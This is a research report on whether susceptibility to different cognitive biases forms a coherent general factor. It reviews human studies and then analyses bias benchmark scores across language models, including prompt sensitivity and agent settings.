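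One component covered base rate neglect, conjunction errors, the gambler's fallacy and judgments from easily recalled examples. Ceschi and colleagues call these "mindware gaps", meaning gaps in learned rules for reasoning, such as those of probability. Anchoring and closely related biases formed a second component. In the third, sunk costs and the endowment effect (valuing a thing more because one owns it) were at the opposite end from undue optimism and the belief that one is better than average. Students who were more prone to sunk costs therefore tended to be less prone to optimism, the reverse of a positive manifold, and the two biases would partly cancel out in a total score.

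The three components explained 32 percent of the variance. If the 17 tasks were unrelated, the top three components in a sample of 289 people would typically explain nearly a quarter by chance, so the structure is real but weak. The students answered many of the tasks only once or twice, so noise could account for some of the weakness.

*Individual differences in decision-making* (Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle, 2022) tests the disagreement most directly. Berthet and colleagues gave participants the six A-DMC tasks and four tasks from research on heuristics and biases, and ensured that the scores were adequately reliable. The A-DMC tasks alone could reasonably form one general measure, but for all ten tasks together, two factors fitted better. They interpret one factor as mindware gaps and the other as "contaminated mindware", Stanovich's term for acquired beliefs that distort reasoning.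 This suggests that the two camps disagreed partly because they analysed different tasks.

Erceg, Galić and Bubić found some evidence for a single, weak rationality factor in both studies reported in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*. But skill with numbers and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to look for evidence against one's own views) explained most of the factor's variance, 61 percent in one study and 75 percent in the other.

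### Seventeen biases in a national panel

Most of these samples were students, who vary less than the general population, and less variation tends to lower correlations. The economists Victor Stango, Joanne Yoong and Jonathan Zinman avoided this problem by using the American Life Panel, a nationally representative group of adults who answer online surveys. They measured 17 biases in more than 1,400 people, including overconfidence, loss aversion, the gambler's fallacy and inconsistent choices. *The Quest for Parsimony in Behavioral Economics* (Stango, Yoong and Zinman, 2017) reports that their search for a common factor "largely fails". The correlations between biases were low, and the best single factor did not help explain people's finances once other characteristics were taken into account.

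Stango and colleagues had more success with a much cruder measure, a count of how many of the 17 biases each person showed. People with higher counts were in worse financial condition, even after controls for demographics, attitudes to risk, patience, cognitive skills and the effort they put into the survey. Because the count treats slight and severe biases alike, they also built an index of how strongly people showed each bias, which also predicted finances. The direction of a bias mattered too. Overconfidence and underestimating compound interest were among the biases associated with worse finances, while the reverse errors, such as underconfidence, showed no clear pattern.

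Three years after the first round, 845 of the panelists took the same survey again. With two measurements of each bias, researchers can separate the stable part of a score from the noise, because the noise in a person's 2014 answer should be unrelated to the noise in their 2017 answer. Stango and Zinman used this method in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020) and found that the 17 biases were positively correlated, at 0.13 on average. They had also sorted the biases into six groups whose members theory suggested should go together, such as the three kinds of overconfidence. The average correlation was 0.25 within the groups, which implies about 0.11 for biases from different groups.

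The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases. Only about one in twenty showed fewer than six, and nobody showed all 17. Whether a person showed a particular bias was only weakly predictable from their other biases.

These weak correlations also help explain why a simple count over a long enough battery can indicate a person's overall tendency even when no single bias does. If a single factor produced an average correlation of 0.13, it would account for about 13 percent of the stable variance in a typical bias, but about 72 percent of the variance in the sum of all 17, because the variance specific to each bias tends to average out. The real figure is lower, since the count uses noisy yes-or-no scores and some of the correlation comes from narrower groups of biases.

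The number of factors has depended on which measures were analysed. In the 2020 version of their paper, Stango and Zinman combined the biases with measures of patience, risk aversion, cognitive skills and personality, and reduced the 29 measures to eight factors. Cognitive skills all loaded on one factor, as they normally do, but the biases were spread over several. The published version, *We are all behavioral, more or less*, analysed only the 17 biases and three measures of patience and risk aversion, and found four factors, which concern beliefs, decision quality, the weighing of present against future, and attitudes to risk and uncertainty. The factors for beliefs and decision quality were strongly correlated, and people with weaker cognitive skills tended to show more of both kinds of bias.

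### Rationality and intelligence

A general factor of rationality would be less interesting if it were the same as intelligence. Stanovich has argued for years that the two are distinct. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* argues that the correlation between intelligence and rational thinking is weak enough that many intelligent people could be irrational, even after correcting for unreliable tests and the narrow range of ability among students. Makay (2019), in *Book Review: The Rationality Quotient*, reports that Stanovich has described the correlation as small to medium.

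The book under review introduced a test that Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built to measure rationality directly, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART. It has 20 subtests, which cover anchoring, probabilistic reasoning and scientific reasoning, among other things. Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, pointed to an awkward figure in the book's own data. The full CART correlated at 0.695 with a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. Squaring this gives 48 percent of the variance, and Ritchie expected a fuller intelligence test to explain more. (The review also gives the shared variance as over two-thirds, which confuses the correlation with its square.)

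Ritchie also complained that the book addresses whether rationality has a general factor with only a single, brief principal component analysis. He further objected that Stanovich and colleagues say they are not concerned with whether the CART predicts anything that intelligence tests do not. Such predictions would be the main practical reason for having a separate test, and the book leaves open whether the CART makes them.

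Some evidence does favour the CART, however. According to Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a short test of only the probability and scientific reasoning sections correlated at 0.79 with the remaining sections. If the short test and the remaining sections each correlated at 0.70 with the ability test and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at only 0.49. The sections therefore seem to share something that the ability test missed, although the ability test was short and word-based, so it probably missed a fair amount of intelligence as well.

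Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, measured ability far more thoroughly. They gave 331 people from Georgia Tech and the Atlanta area ten tests of reasoning, working memory and control of attention, along with four rationality tests. These covered conjunction errors, two kinds of base rate neglect, and the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cards they must turn over to check a rule. They estimated a correlation of 0.54 between the factors behind the two sets of tests. Using factors removes most of the effect of noise. A model in which rationality and intelligence were the same thing fitted significantly worse.

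They also fitted a bifactor model, with one general factor across all the tests and a second factor for the rationality tests alone. The loadings on the second factor were 0.73 for conjunction errors, 0.48 for base rate neglect and 0.27 for the Wason task, only slightly lower than before they controlled for general ability. This suggests that the rationality tests share something beyond general ability.

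The leftover factor may not be a common rationality. In one of the four tests, people estimated probabilities such as how likely a patient with a positive test result was to have skin cancer. Those who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one. Burgoyne and colleagues left this test out of the factor, and acknowledge that the result could count as evidence against a common rationality. With only three tests left, the one-factor model could hardly fail to fit the data. In the two tests with high loadings, people judged which of two statements about a person was more probable, so the factor may just be a grasp of probability or familiarity with that style of question. Burgoyne and colleagues also say that it mainly reflects probabilistic reasoning.

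Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*, tested what could explain the correlations between biases. They gave 250 psychology students seven bias tasks and measured their reasoning ability, their general confidence in their answers, and how sure they needed to be before acting. To measure the last of these, they had students play a doctor who could either treat a patient or order a blood test, and estimated the confidence level at which students switched to treatment. Students who reasoned better, felt less confident and demanded more certainty showed less bias. Once they accounted for all three measures, the bias tasks no longer correlated with one another. With 250 people, remaining correlations of about 0.1 would be hard to tell from zero, but any that remained were clearly small.

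This is compatible with Burgoyne and colleagues' result, since they controlled only for ability, and with Erceg and colleagues' finding that numeracy and open-mindedness explain most of the factor in their data. Based on these studies, I think people who avoid many biases tend to have a few broader qualities, some of which intelligence tests measure (reasoning, numeracy) and some of which they don't (caution, willingness to reconsider). Stango and Zinman's figures suggest a similar division. Individual cognitive skills correlated with the biases at −0.25 on average, which would by itself make two biases correlate at about 0.06, roughly half of the 0.13 they found. However, people with better cognitive skills were more prone to two of the biases, aversion to losses and aversion to gambles with unknown odds.

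### Whether noise hides a stronger factor

Unreliable bias tasks partly explain why the general factor looks weak, because noise shrinks correlations. The sunk-cost task in Parker and colleagues' youth battery had only two questions and a reliability of about 0.1, and it did not load on the general factor. The adult battery's version has ten questions and a reliability of 0.55, and its loading was 0.31. The problem is also widespread. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of 108 studies that measured 41 biases, concludes that some biases still lack reliable measures.

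But correcting for noise doesn't raise the correlations much. For the A-DMC, a rough correction based on the tasks' average reliability gives an average correlation of about 0.3 in the original sample, 0.4 among the Slovak students and 0.2 among the 30-year-olds. Six of the seven scales in Teovanovic and colleagues' study had reliabilities above 0.70, so correlations below 0.20 between those scales would stay below 0.29 after correction. Stango and Zinman's 0.13 already includes a correction. No correction would make the original −0.01 correlation between framing and sunk costs positive.

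These reliabilities could be too high, which would make the corrections too small. Most of them measure how consistently people answer similar questions in one sitting. Under/overconfidence had a reliability of 0.76 in the youth battery and 0.80 in the adult one, but the two scores correlated at −0.03 over 11 years. The score is the difference between people's average confidence and the share of questions they got right, which were each much more stable, correlating at 0.54 and 0.45 over the same period. A difference score can therefore be consistent within one session and still tell us little about the same person years later.

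This objection applies less to Stango and Zinman's method, because they estimated noise from answers given three years apart. Their method would still mistake a misunderstanding for a real bias if someone misread a question the same way in each round. I think their result is the hardest to reconcile with a strong general factor. However, their 17 biases include several attitudes to risk that may be preferences rather than errors, and a battery of pure reasoning errors would probably have shown higher correlations.

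### How coherent biases are in people

Susceptibility to different biases is partly coherent in people. If two tasks are uncorrelated, someone who is more biased than the median person on one has a 50 percent chance of being above the median on the other. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, that chance rises to about 54 percent at a correlation of 0.13, Stango and Zinman's average for all biases, and 58 percent at 0.25, their average for related ones. Burgoyne and colleagues' two similar probability tests correlated at 0.49, which gives 66 percent. The three tests of reasoning ability in the same study correlated at between 0.56 and 0.66, which gives roughly 69 to 73 percent.

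Errors in probability and logic are moderately correlated with each other, and they are also the biases most closely tied to cognitive ability. Anchoring, sunk costs and attitudes to losses are largely independent, and the factors they load on vary with the sample and the tasks. An overall score from a long battery is stable enough to predict a little about people's lives, but it poorly predicts whether a particular person will show a particular bias. If average correlations between biases across language models were 0.1 to 0.3, bias would be about as coherent in models as it is in people. Correlations of 0.6 would make bias in models more like intelligence in humans, and the human studies would not explain why.

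## Whether different biases rise and fall together across models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reported how susceptibility to different cognitive biases correlates across language models, or to have factor-analysed it. Researchers have scored dozens of models on dozens of biases, but they mostly compare models with one another or with people.

*Rationality Check!*, the benchmark that averages many scales into one score, lists an analysis of how its domains relate. Its psychology domain consists of questionnaires on matters such as emotion regulation, and its game theory domain has copies of a model play one another, so correlations between such domains wouldn't show whether models prone to anchoring are also prone to framing effects. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) is more relevant because it applies principal component analysis to models'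 bias scores. But it uses the analysis to group the models, which separate by the pretrained model they were built on. This grouping doesn't show whether the biases are related, since two models can have similar bias profiles either way.

*CogBattery* (2026) tests 54 models on 13 tasks, mostly of memory and attention, and compares the average correlation between tasks of the same type with the average between tasks of different types. It repeats this comparison for two samples of people. The same analysis of bias tests would show whether different biases rise and fall together across models, but nobody seems to have done it. The best available evidence therefore comes from bias scores that researchers published for other reasons.

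### Thirty biases in twenty models

The most useful such dataset comes from Malberg and colleagues, who ran their benchmark in 2024 on 20 models from eight developers, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results describe an earlier generation.

Malberg and colleagues chose the 30 biases that management publications mention most often. They had GPT-4o write the benchmark's 200 scenarios, eight for each of 25 industry groups. For each bias, they generated five test cases per scenario, or 1,000 in total. Each model could reason freely before choosing an option, and half of the tests listed the options in reverse order. A manual check of 300 test cases found three with flaws that could affect the result.

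Every bias appeared in at least some models, and most average scores were in the same direction as the human bias. The two clear exceptions were status quo bias, which averaged −0.42, and the disposition effect, which averaged −0.69. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell holdings that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Malberg and colleagues interpret negative scores on both tests as a preference for change.

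The models differed a lot on some biases and very little on others. Loss aversion ranged from zero for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for WizardLM-2 8x22B, while every model scored between 0 and 0.14 on optimism bias. Confirmation bias scores seemed to fall mostly into two groups. Thirteen of the 20 models scored within 0.1 of zero, but Llama 3.1 70B and two Gemma 2 models scored about 0.7. The larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.03. When a few models account for most of the variation in a bias, its correlations with other biases depend heavily on those models.

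Malberg and colleagues also clustered the models by their average scores. Some models from the same family were close together, including the two Gemma models, the two WizardLM models and the two smallest Llamas, but others differed considerably. A model's overall level of bias had no clear relationship to its size or its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

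A model's average absolute score across all 30 biases counts noise as bias, so it can't be read directly as a rationality score. The published averages run from 0.32 to 0.41 for the 20 models, while the random baseline scores 0.54 because of this noise. A difference of a few hundredths between two models could therefore mean only that one answers more erratically.

### Correlations between individual biases

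The correlations in this section were calculated for this report from the heatmap published with the benchmark, which gives every model's signed score on every bias, rounded.

Across the 20 models, anchoring and hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as more predictable once it is known) correlate at 0.29, anchoring and loss aversion at 0.07, and loss aversion and hindsight bias at 0.02. The biases therefore appear nearly independent, but these estimates are very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the 0.29 correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.65, and the other two are similarly wide. The intervals are also calculated as if the 20 models were independent, although five are Llama models.

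Three pairs are also too few to represent the 435 that 30 biases form. The correlations for these three average 0.13, but including framing adds three more pairs and raises the average to 0.25. Anchoring and framing correlate at 0.50, so someone who looked only at those two biases might conclude that models have a general susceptibility to bias.

The table shows all six correlations, and what happens to them when one or two models are left out.

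| Pair of biases | All 20 models | Without Llama 3.2 1B | Also without WizardLM-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring and hindsight | 0.29 | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| Anchoring and loss aversion | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Loss aversion and hindsight | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
| Anchoring and framing | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Framing and hindsight | 0.41 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Framing and loss aversion | 0.22 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

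### How one failing model creates apparent coherence

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the 20 models, is worth leaving out. It failed to choose any option in 33 percent of the tests, the highest failure rate in the set, and Malberg and colleagues doubt that sound reasoning explains its low average bias. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), it was also one of five models, out of 56, that gave the same number for every item of a personality questionnaire, including items with opposite meanings.

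A model that cannot follow the questions will tend to look unbiased. If it picks options at random, its shifts between the control and treatment prompts cancel out, so its signed scores average about zero. If it always picks the same option, it doesn't shift at all and scores exactly zero on most of the tests. Either way, it will score low on every bias that most models show. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.10 on framing, 0.15 on anchoring, 0.12 on hindsight and 0.02 on loss aversion, each well below the average for the 20 models.

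One such model can produce a sizeable correlation by itself. Suppose that two biases are completely unrelated among 19 models, and that a twentieth model scores d standard deviations below the others' average on both. The correlation across all 20 is then

r = 0.95d² / (18 + 0.95d²)

This gives 0.17 if d is 2 and 0.32 if d is 3. Removing Llama 3.2 1B lowers the correlation between framing and hindsight bias from 0.41 to 0.12, because that model is about five standard deviations below the others on framing and about two below them on hindsight.

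On biases that most models reverse, the same model's failure to respond makes it look more biased than the others. On the disposition effect, for example, it scored −0.10, while most of the others scored below −0.7. The same failure makes it look less biased than the others on framing, which lowers the correlation between the two biases.

Excluding WizardLM-2 7B is harder to justify. It scored −0.05 on anchoring, far below every model except Llama 3.2 1B, and was also fairly low on framing and hindsight. But it scored 0.44 on loss aversion, so it was clearly responding to at least some of the manipulations, and dropping a model because its scores are unusual is bad practice. The last column of the table, which excludes both models, is best read as a test of how fragile the correlations are. All six correlations in that column are between −0.14 and −0.02.

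### The average over all 435 pairs

The average correlation across all 435 pairs of biases is more precise than any single correlation. With each bias given equal weight, it is about 0.05, or about 0.03 without Llama 3.2 1B. If the biases were unrelated and the models independent, the average would rarely exceed about 0.02 by chance. The biases may therefore have a slight tendency to rise and fall together, although that threshold is too low because the models are related and the scores on some biases, such as confirmation bias, are lopsided.

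An average of 0.03 to 0.05 is very low even by human standards. It is close to the 0.02 and 0.04 implied by Aczel and colleagues' two batteries, whose tasks were mostly short and noisy, and well below the 0.13 that Stango and Zinman found after correcting for noise. There could still be a cluster of related biases despite the low average, but a strong general factor affecting all 30 is hard to reconcile with it.

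The small positive average probably doesn't reflect rationality either. When each model's 30 scores are put on a common scale and summed, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and WizardLM-2 7B have the three lowest totals. All five models whose names give a size below 10 billion parameters have below-average totals, and GPT-4o has the highest. If these totals measured irrationality, Llama 3.2 1B would be the most rational model in the study. More plausibly, some small models respond weakly to any change in a prompt, whether or not it should matter.

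### Investor biases in 48 models

In January 2026, Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans released *Artificially Biased Intelligence*, a larger and more recent study of biases in financial decisions. According to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?*, they tested 48 models on 11 biases, with 25 pairs of prompts for each bias.

*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes some of the pairs. One pair describes a bond as having a 90 percent chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or, equivalently, a 10 percent chance of losing it. The models were much more likely to recommend the investment when the wording was positive. In an anchoring test, the models received all the information they needed to value a stock, plus the irrelevant fact that it had traded at $50 a year earlier, and the old price influenced their valuations. The models also showed loss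 aversion, sunk cost effects and sensitivity to the story told about an investment.

Schmitt does not report correlations between the 11 biases, but does report how they changed across model versions. Newer versions were less susceptible to framing and anchoring but showed much stronger loss aversion. This is evidence against a single trait that explains all the differences between models, because a change in such a trait would move all three biases in the same direction.

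Across the 48 models, the trend would also tend to make framing and anchoring correlate positively with each other, simply because older models show more of both, and negatively with loss aversion. One could keep the idea of a general rationality factor by treating loss aversion as a preference and excluding it, but the factor would then cover fewer biases.

### Whether poor tests could hide a stronger relationship

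Someone who believes in a general factor could reply that these correlations are low because the tests are noisy or don't measure the biases they are meant to.

Noise is small in Malberg and colleagues' data. The random baseline has a true score of zero on every bias, so the spread of its 30 measured scores, each an average of 1,000 tests, shows how much scores vary by chance. Their standard deviation is about 0.02. The 20 real models' scores have standard deviations of 0.17 on anchoring, 0.22 on loss aversion and 0.12 on hindsight bias. Chance would account for less than 4 percent of the variance in each, so correcting for it would hardly change the correlations. Noise matters more for biases on which the models barely differ, such as optimism bias, where the standard deviation is about 0.03.

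Scores are noisier in smaller studies. With 25 tests instead of 1,000, chance variation would be about 6.3 (√40) times larger, and the random baseline's scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly as large as the real differences between models on anchoring. Real models answer more consistently than the baseline, so their scores on 25 pairs of prompts should vary less by chance. Correlations from the investor study would probably still need a substantial correction for noise.

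The more serious problem is that Malberg and colleagues use only one test design per bias. A thousand variations on one anchoring template can precisely measure a model's response to that template without measuring anchoring in general. Their loss aversion test also has the design flaws described earlier, so its correlation of 0.07 with anchoring is weak evidence about loss aversion itself.

Tests of loss aversion seem to disagree. The investor study found that newer models were more loss-averse, but Kraishan found that loss aversion leaned in the opposite direction from humans in all seven models tested. Those models were newer than the 20 that Malberg and colleagues tested. The reversal was not statistically reliable because there were only five items per bias, and the order of subtraction in the score may have affected its sign. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that went in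 the human direction.

*The Bias is in the Details* scores 45 models without a control prompt, and nine of them also appear in Malberg and colleagues' study. Across these nine, the two studies' anchoring scores correlate at −0.13 and their framing scores at −0.16. Nine models are too few to rule out moderate agreement, but there is no sign that the benchmarks rank models similarly, even on the same bias. How coherent the biases look also depends on the benchmark. The eight biases in *The Bias is in the Details* correlate at about 0.5 on average across all 45 models, but at only about 0.2 among the 17 that are closed or have at least 24 billion parameters.

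Correlations between different biases are hard to interpret without knowing how well different tests of the same bias agree. Suppose that two anchoring tests correlate at 0.5 across models, and so do two hindsight tests. A true correlation of 0.6 between anchoring and hindsight bias would then appear as only 0.3, which is about what Malberg and colleagues' data show for that pair. Correcting for the same level of agreement would raise the average correlation across all 435 pairs from 0.05 to 0.10. Unreliable tests could therefore make a moderate relationship between particular biases look weak, but they would have to be very unreliable to obscure a strong factor common to all 30.

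## How far bias scores depend on the prompt and setting

Two benchmarks ranked the same nine models by susceptibility to anchoring, and the rankings were almost unrelated. One of the benchmarks may be a poor test, or the models may have no fixed order because which one is most susceptible depends on the prompt.

A change of prompt can make every model more biased by about the same amount, which leaves their order, and any correlation with other biases, as it was. It can also affect some models more than others and so reorder them, and only this threatens the idea of a trait. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on generalizability theory, which separates the two effects by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. The tutorial applies the theory to ratings of language learners, but the same calculation suits bias scores. For a single bias, the reliability of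 a ranking of models by their average scores is

M / (M + I/w + E/(w × r))

Here M is the variance between models that holds across wordings, I is the variance from models reacting differently to different wordings, and E is the variance between runs. The averages cover w wordings with r runs of each. Shifts that affect all models equally don't appear in the formula.

Suppose M and I are both 0.4 and E is 0.2. One run of one wording gives a reliability of 0.40. A hundred runs of that wording raise it only to 0.50, while ten wordings with one run each raise it to 0.87. A researcher who repeated the hundred runs would get nearly identical averages, and could easily mistake that for evidence that the ranking holds across wordings.

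### Repeated runs and rewording

In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) tested seven early chatbots, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on twelve reasoning problems, ten times each. The same model often solved a problem in one run and reasoned illogically about it in the next. Most of the wrong answers did not match a known human bias. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 22 percent of its responses, but it made other kinds of error in 44 percent. Ten runs are also too few for a precise score on one problem, since a model that gives the biased answer half the time would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

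Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left the models' temperature, which controls randomness, at its default. Researchers often set it to zero to get consistent answers, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that answers can still vary at zero because of tiny numerical differences in the computation and because companies update models without notice.

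Some recent models are far steadier. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a coin toss for 20 tokens or a sure payment of between 5 and 15, and estimated the payment at which each model switched to the sure option. An attitude to risk isn't a bias in itself, but it shouldn't depend on phrasing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the switching point barely moved across repeated runs or across dozens of rewordings. Claude Opus 5's had a standard deviation of 0.3 tokens across runs. It varied by about 0.9 tokens across rewordings, even without the most extreme fifth of them, and by 1.5 depending on whether the model saw all the payments together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures measure spread, so it was the least stable.)

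Models that answer more consistently can still be hard to rank. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they more often calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. All three sizes of GPT-5.6 switched within half a token of the risk-neutral point, so there is little difference between them to measure.

A model's results can be repeatable even when they depend heavily on the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of models used as judges, reports a test-retest reliability of 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, although the order of the candidate answers strongly affected its verdicts.

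Rewording a prompt usually changes a model's answers somewhat more than repeating it does. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of ordinary benchmark questions when the researchers paraphrased them. *BiAxisBias* (2026) separates the effect of rewording from that of repetition by asking eight models about 40 statements, sometimes in new words and sometimes in identical ones. Answers disagreed 7.0 percent of the time when the wording differed and 4.2 percent of the time when it was identical. More than half of the apparent effect of rewording was therefore noise, and with only eight models the remainder could be chance. Changing the task procedure mattered more, reversing the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

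A bias test needs the same kind of baseline. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares how often models change their decision after a reframing with how often they change it after a paraphrase. Decisions flipped 21 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase when the narration carried a value judgment, but no more often when it was only more vivid. Without the paraphrase baseline, the flips after vivid narration would have looked like a bias.

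### More detail in the prompt

Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases in *The Bias is in the Details*, the largest study of prompt detail. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists and used a program to produce 25 versions of each, with different names and numbers. In one example, a well-qualified job candidate seems irritable. The model can answer that the candidate is a poor fit, which would show overattribution (blaming a person's character for what the situation may explain), or it can choose to ask whether something is wrong.

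Each scenario came in five versions with increasing detail. The second added context and a clear instruction, the third listed subtasks, the fourth described a good answer, and the fifth supplied further true information. The models answered freely, and a program inferred their choice from the wording of each response. Irrelevant answers counted as resisting the bias, so a model that went off topic would appear less biased than it should.

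Across more than 2.8 million responses, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Varying the temperature between 0.2 and 0.8 in 20 of the models had a detectable effect only on confirmation bias. With thousands of prompts per bias, randomness in individual answers mostly averages out.

The effect of detail depended on the bias. The table gives the average resistance of all 45 models, where 1 means no biased answers.

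| Bias | Least detail (level 1) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Most detail (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.611 | 0.649 | 0.625 | 0.621 | 0.643 |
| Availability | 0.722 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Confirmation | 0.870 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.891 |
| Framing | 0.473 | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.549 |
| Interpretation | 0.555 | 0.611 | 0.605 | 0.651 | 0.640 |
| Loss aversion | 0.542 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.630 |
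| Representativeness | 0.442 | 0.396 | 0.502 | 0.507 | 0.485 |
| Overattribution | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.523 | 0.547 | 0.539 |

The paper's headline figures, a gain of up to 14.9 percent for availability and a loss of up to 8.8 percent for overattribution, are percentage-point changes. The second figure appears to be a mistake. Resistance to overattribution fell by 14.4 points between levels 1 and 3, and 8.8 points is the improvement for framing.

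Moving from level 1 to level 2 raised six of the eight bias resistance scores and lowered two, whereas a gain in general rationality should have raised all eight. Levels 3 and 4 are a more direct test, since they often include instructions to weigh each option carefully and be objective. Between levels 2 and 4, five scores rose and three fell, so even asking the model to be rational did not raise its resistance to every bias.

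The researchers suggest that extra context in the overattribution scenarios draws attention to the person's behaviour. That effect would be specific to overattribution, so it would be compatible with a common factor. These averages also don't show whether the models' ranking changed. If detail lowered every model's resistance to overattribution by the same 0.14, the ranking would stay the same and overattribution would correlate with the other biases as before. The researchers report that scores depended on the combination of model and prompt set, but such an interaction also appears when models shift by different amounts without changing rank.

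### Conversation and answer format

Bias tests usually ask a model a question with no prior conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tested eight models on nine biases by adding an earlier user message to prompts from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. The message either was neutral or expressed the user's own bias. Even a neutral message raised the average absolute bias score of seven models by 0.02 to 0.09 and lowered that of Claude 3.5 Haiku by 0.10.

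Claude 3.5 Haiku was the fourth most biased of the eight models when there was no earlier message and the least biased when there was a neutral one. The rank correlation between those two conditions, calculated from the published averages, is 0.57. Between the neutral and biased messages it is 0.93, so adding an earlier message changed the models' order more than making that message biased did. These scores average nine biases, so the order on any one bias may be less stable.

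The effect of a biased user message depended on which bias was being tested, and little on which bias the message contained. Compared with no message, a biased message increased the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take, in all eight models. No other bias rose so consistently. Compared with a neutral message, a biased one tended to reduce the bandwagon effect and availability bias.

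Changing how models are asked to answer can also shrink the differences between them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* compares asking for a single number with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. On its anchoring index, 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means it had a full effect. When the anchor was said to come from a random-number generator, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 with one estimate to 0.34 with five, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Qwen3-8B still had the higher index, but the gap between the two models shrank from 0.91 to 0.14.

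These anchoring figures are descriptive. The study also included 45 preregistered tests of various bias and format effects, 11 of which confirmed an effect. In one test, models estimated how likely an outcome was just after learning that it had happened. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

### Answering a question and acting as an agent

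Models increasingly work as agents that search, open files and decide what to do next. Such a change in setting may affect bias scores more than rewording the prompt does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which tested models' preferences between countries, changing the deployment context significantly shifted 76 percent of the preferences, compared with 34 percent for paraphrasing.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured biases directly in ten models. To test anchoring, they invented facts, such as who directed a fictional symposium, and for each wrote three documents that gave the right answer and two that gave a wrong one. In the passive condition, the prompt contained all five documents in full. In the active condition, the model had three tool calls to search for and open documents, and either a right or a wrong document appeared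 at the top of its first page of results. The score is how much more often the model gave the wrong answer when a wrong document came first than when a right one did. This is a looser sense of anchoring than one in which a number shifts an estimate.

In the passive condition, nine of the ten models scored within one percentage point of zero, and the other, Qwen3-Next, scored 7.5. As agents, the models scored between 7.6 and 66. The comparison is confounded because agents saw only snippets until they used a call to open a document, and the passive results came from earlier runs that also shuffled the other documents. Xiao and Yu therefore attribute the difference to the setting as a whole. The passive scores are also too close together to show whether the models' ranking changed.

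Their checks on the search interface are more informative about ranking. Two earlier versions inserted a document at the top of the results, while the main version swapped two documents already there. The first version also enforced the three-call limit only once per turn, so a model could exceed it by sending several requests together. The table gives the effects in percentage points for nine models, leaving out Claude Fable 5, which returned many empty responses.

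| Model | Anchoring, limit per turn | Anchoring, limit per call | Anchoring, main version | Sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 28.0 | 45.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 37.5 | 42.5 | 34.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.5 | 33.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
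| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 17.4 |

MiniMax M2.5 comes first every time and Qwen3-Next is always in the top three, but the rest of the order is much less stable. The rank correlation between the first version and the main one is only 0.17, and the other two pairs of versions correlate at 0.43 and 0.58. Some of the movement is chance, since most of these figures have a margin of error of roughly five to eight points, but Claude Opus 5's rise from 7 to 36 is far too large to be chance. In the main version, all of Opus 5's errors came when it had not opened a document that supported the right answer. The looser limit may simply have let it read more.

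MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of the wrong-first trials in which it had opened a right document. Its score therefore reflects how it uses evidence, whereas Opus 5's reflects which evidence it reads. GLM-5 scored low because it declined to choose in 91 percent of the wrong-first trials, which limited its effect to about 9 points at most, however strongly the order influenced it.

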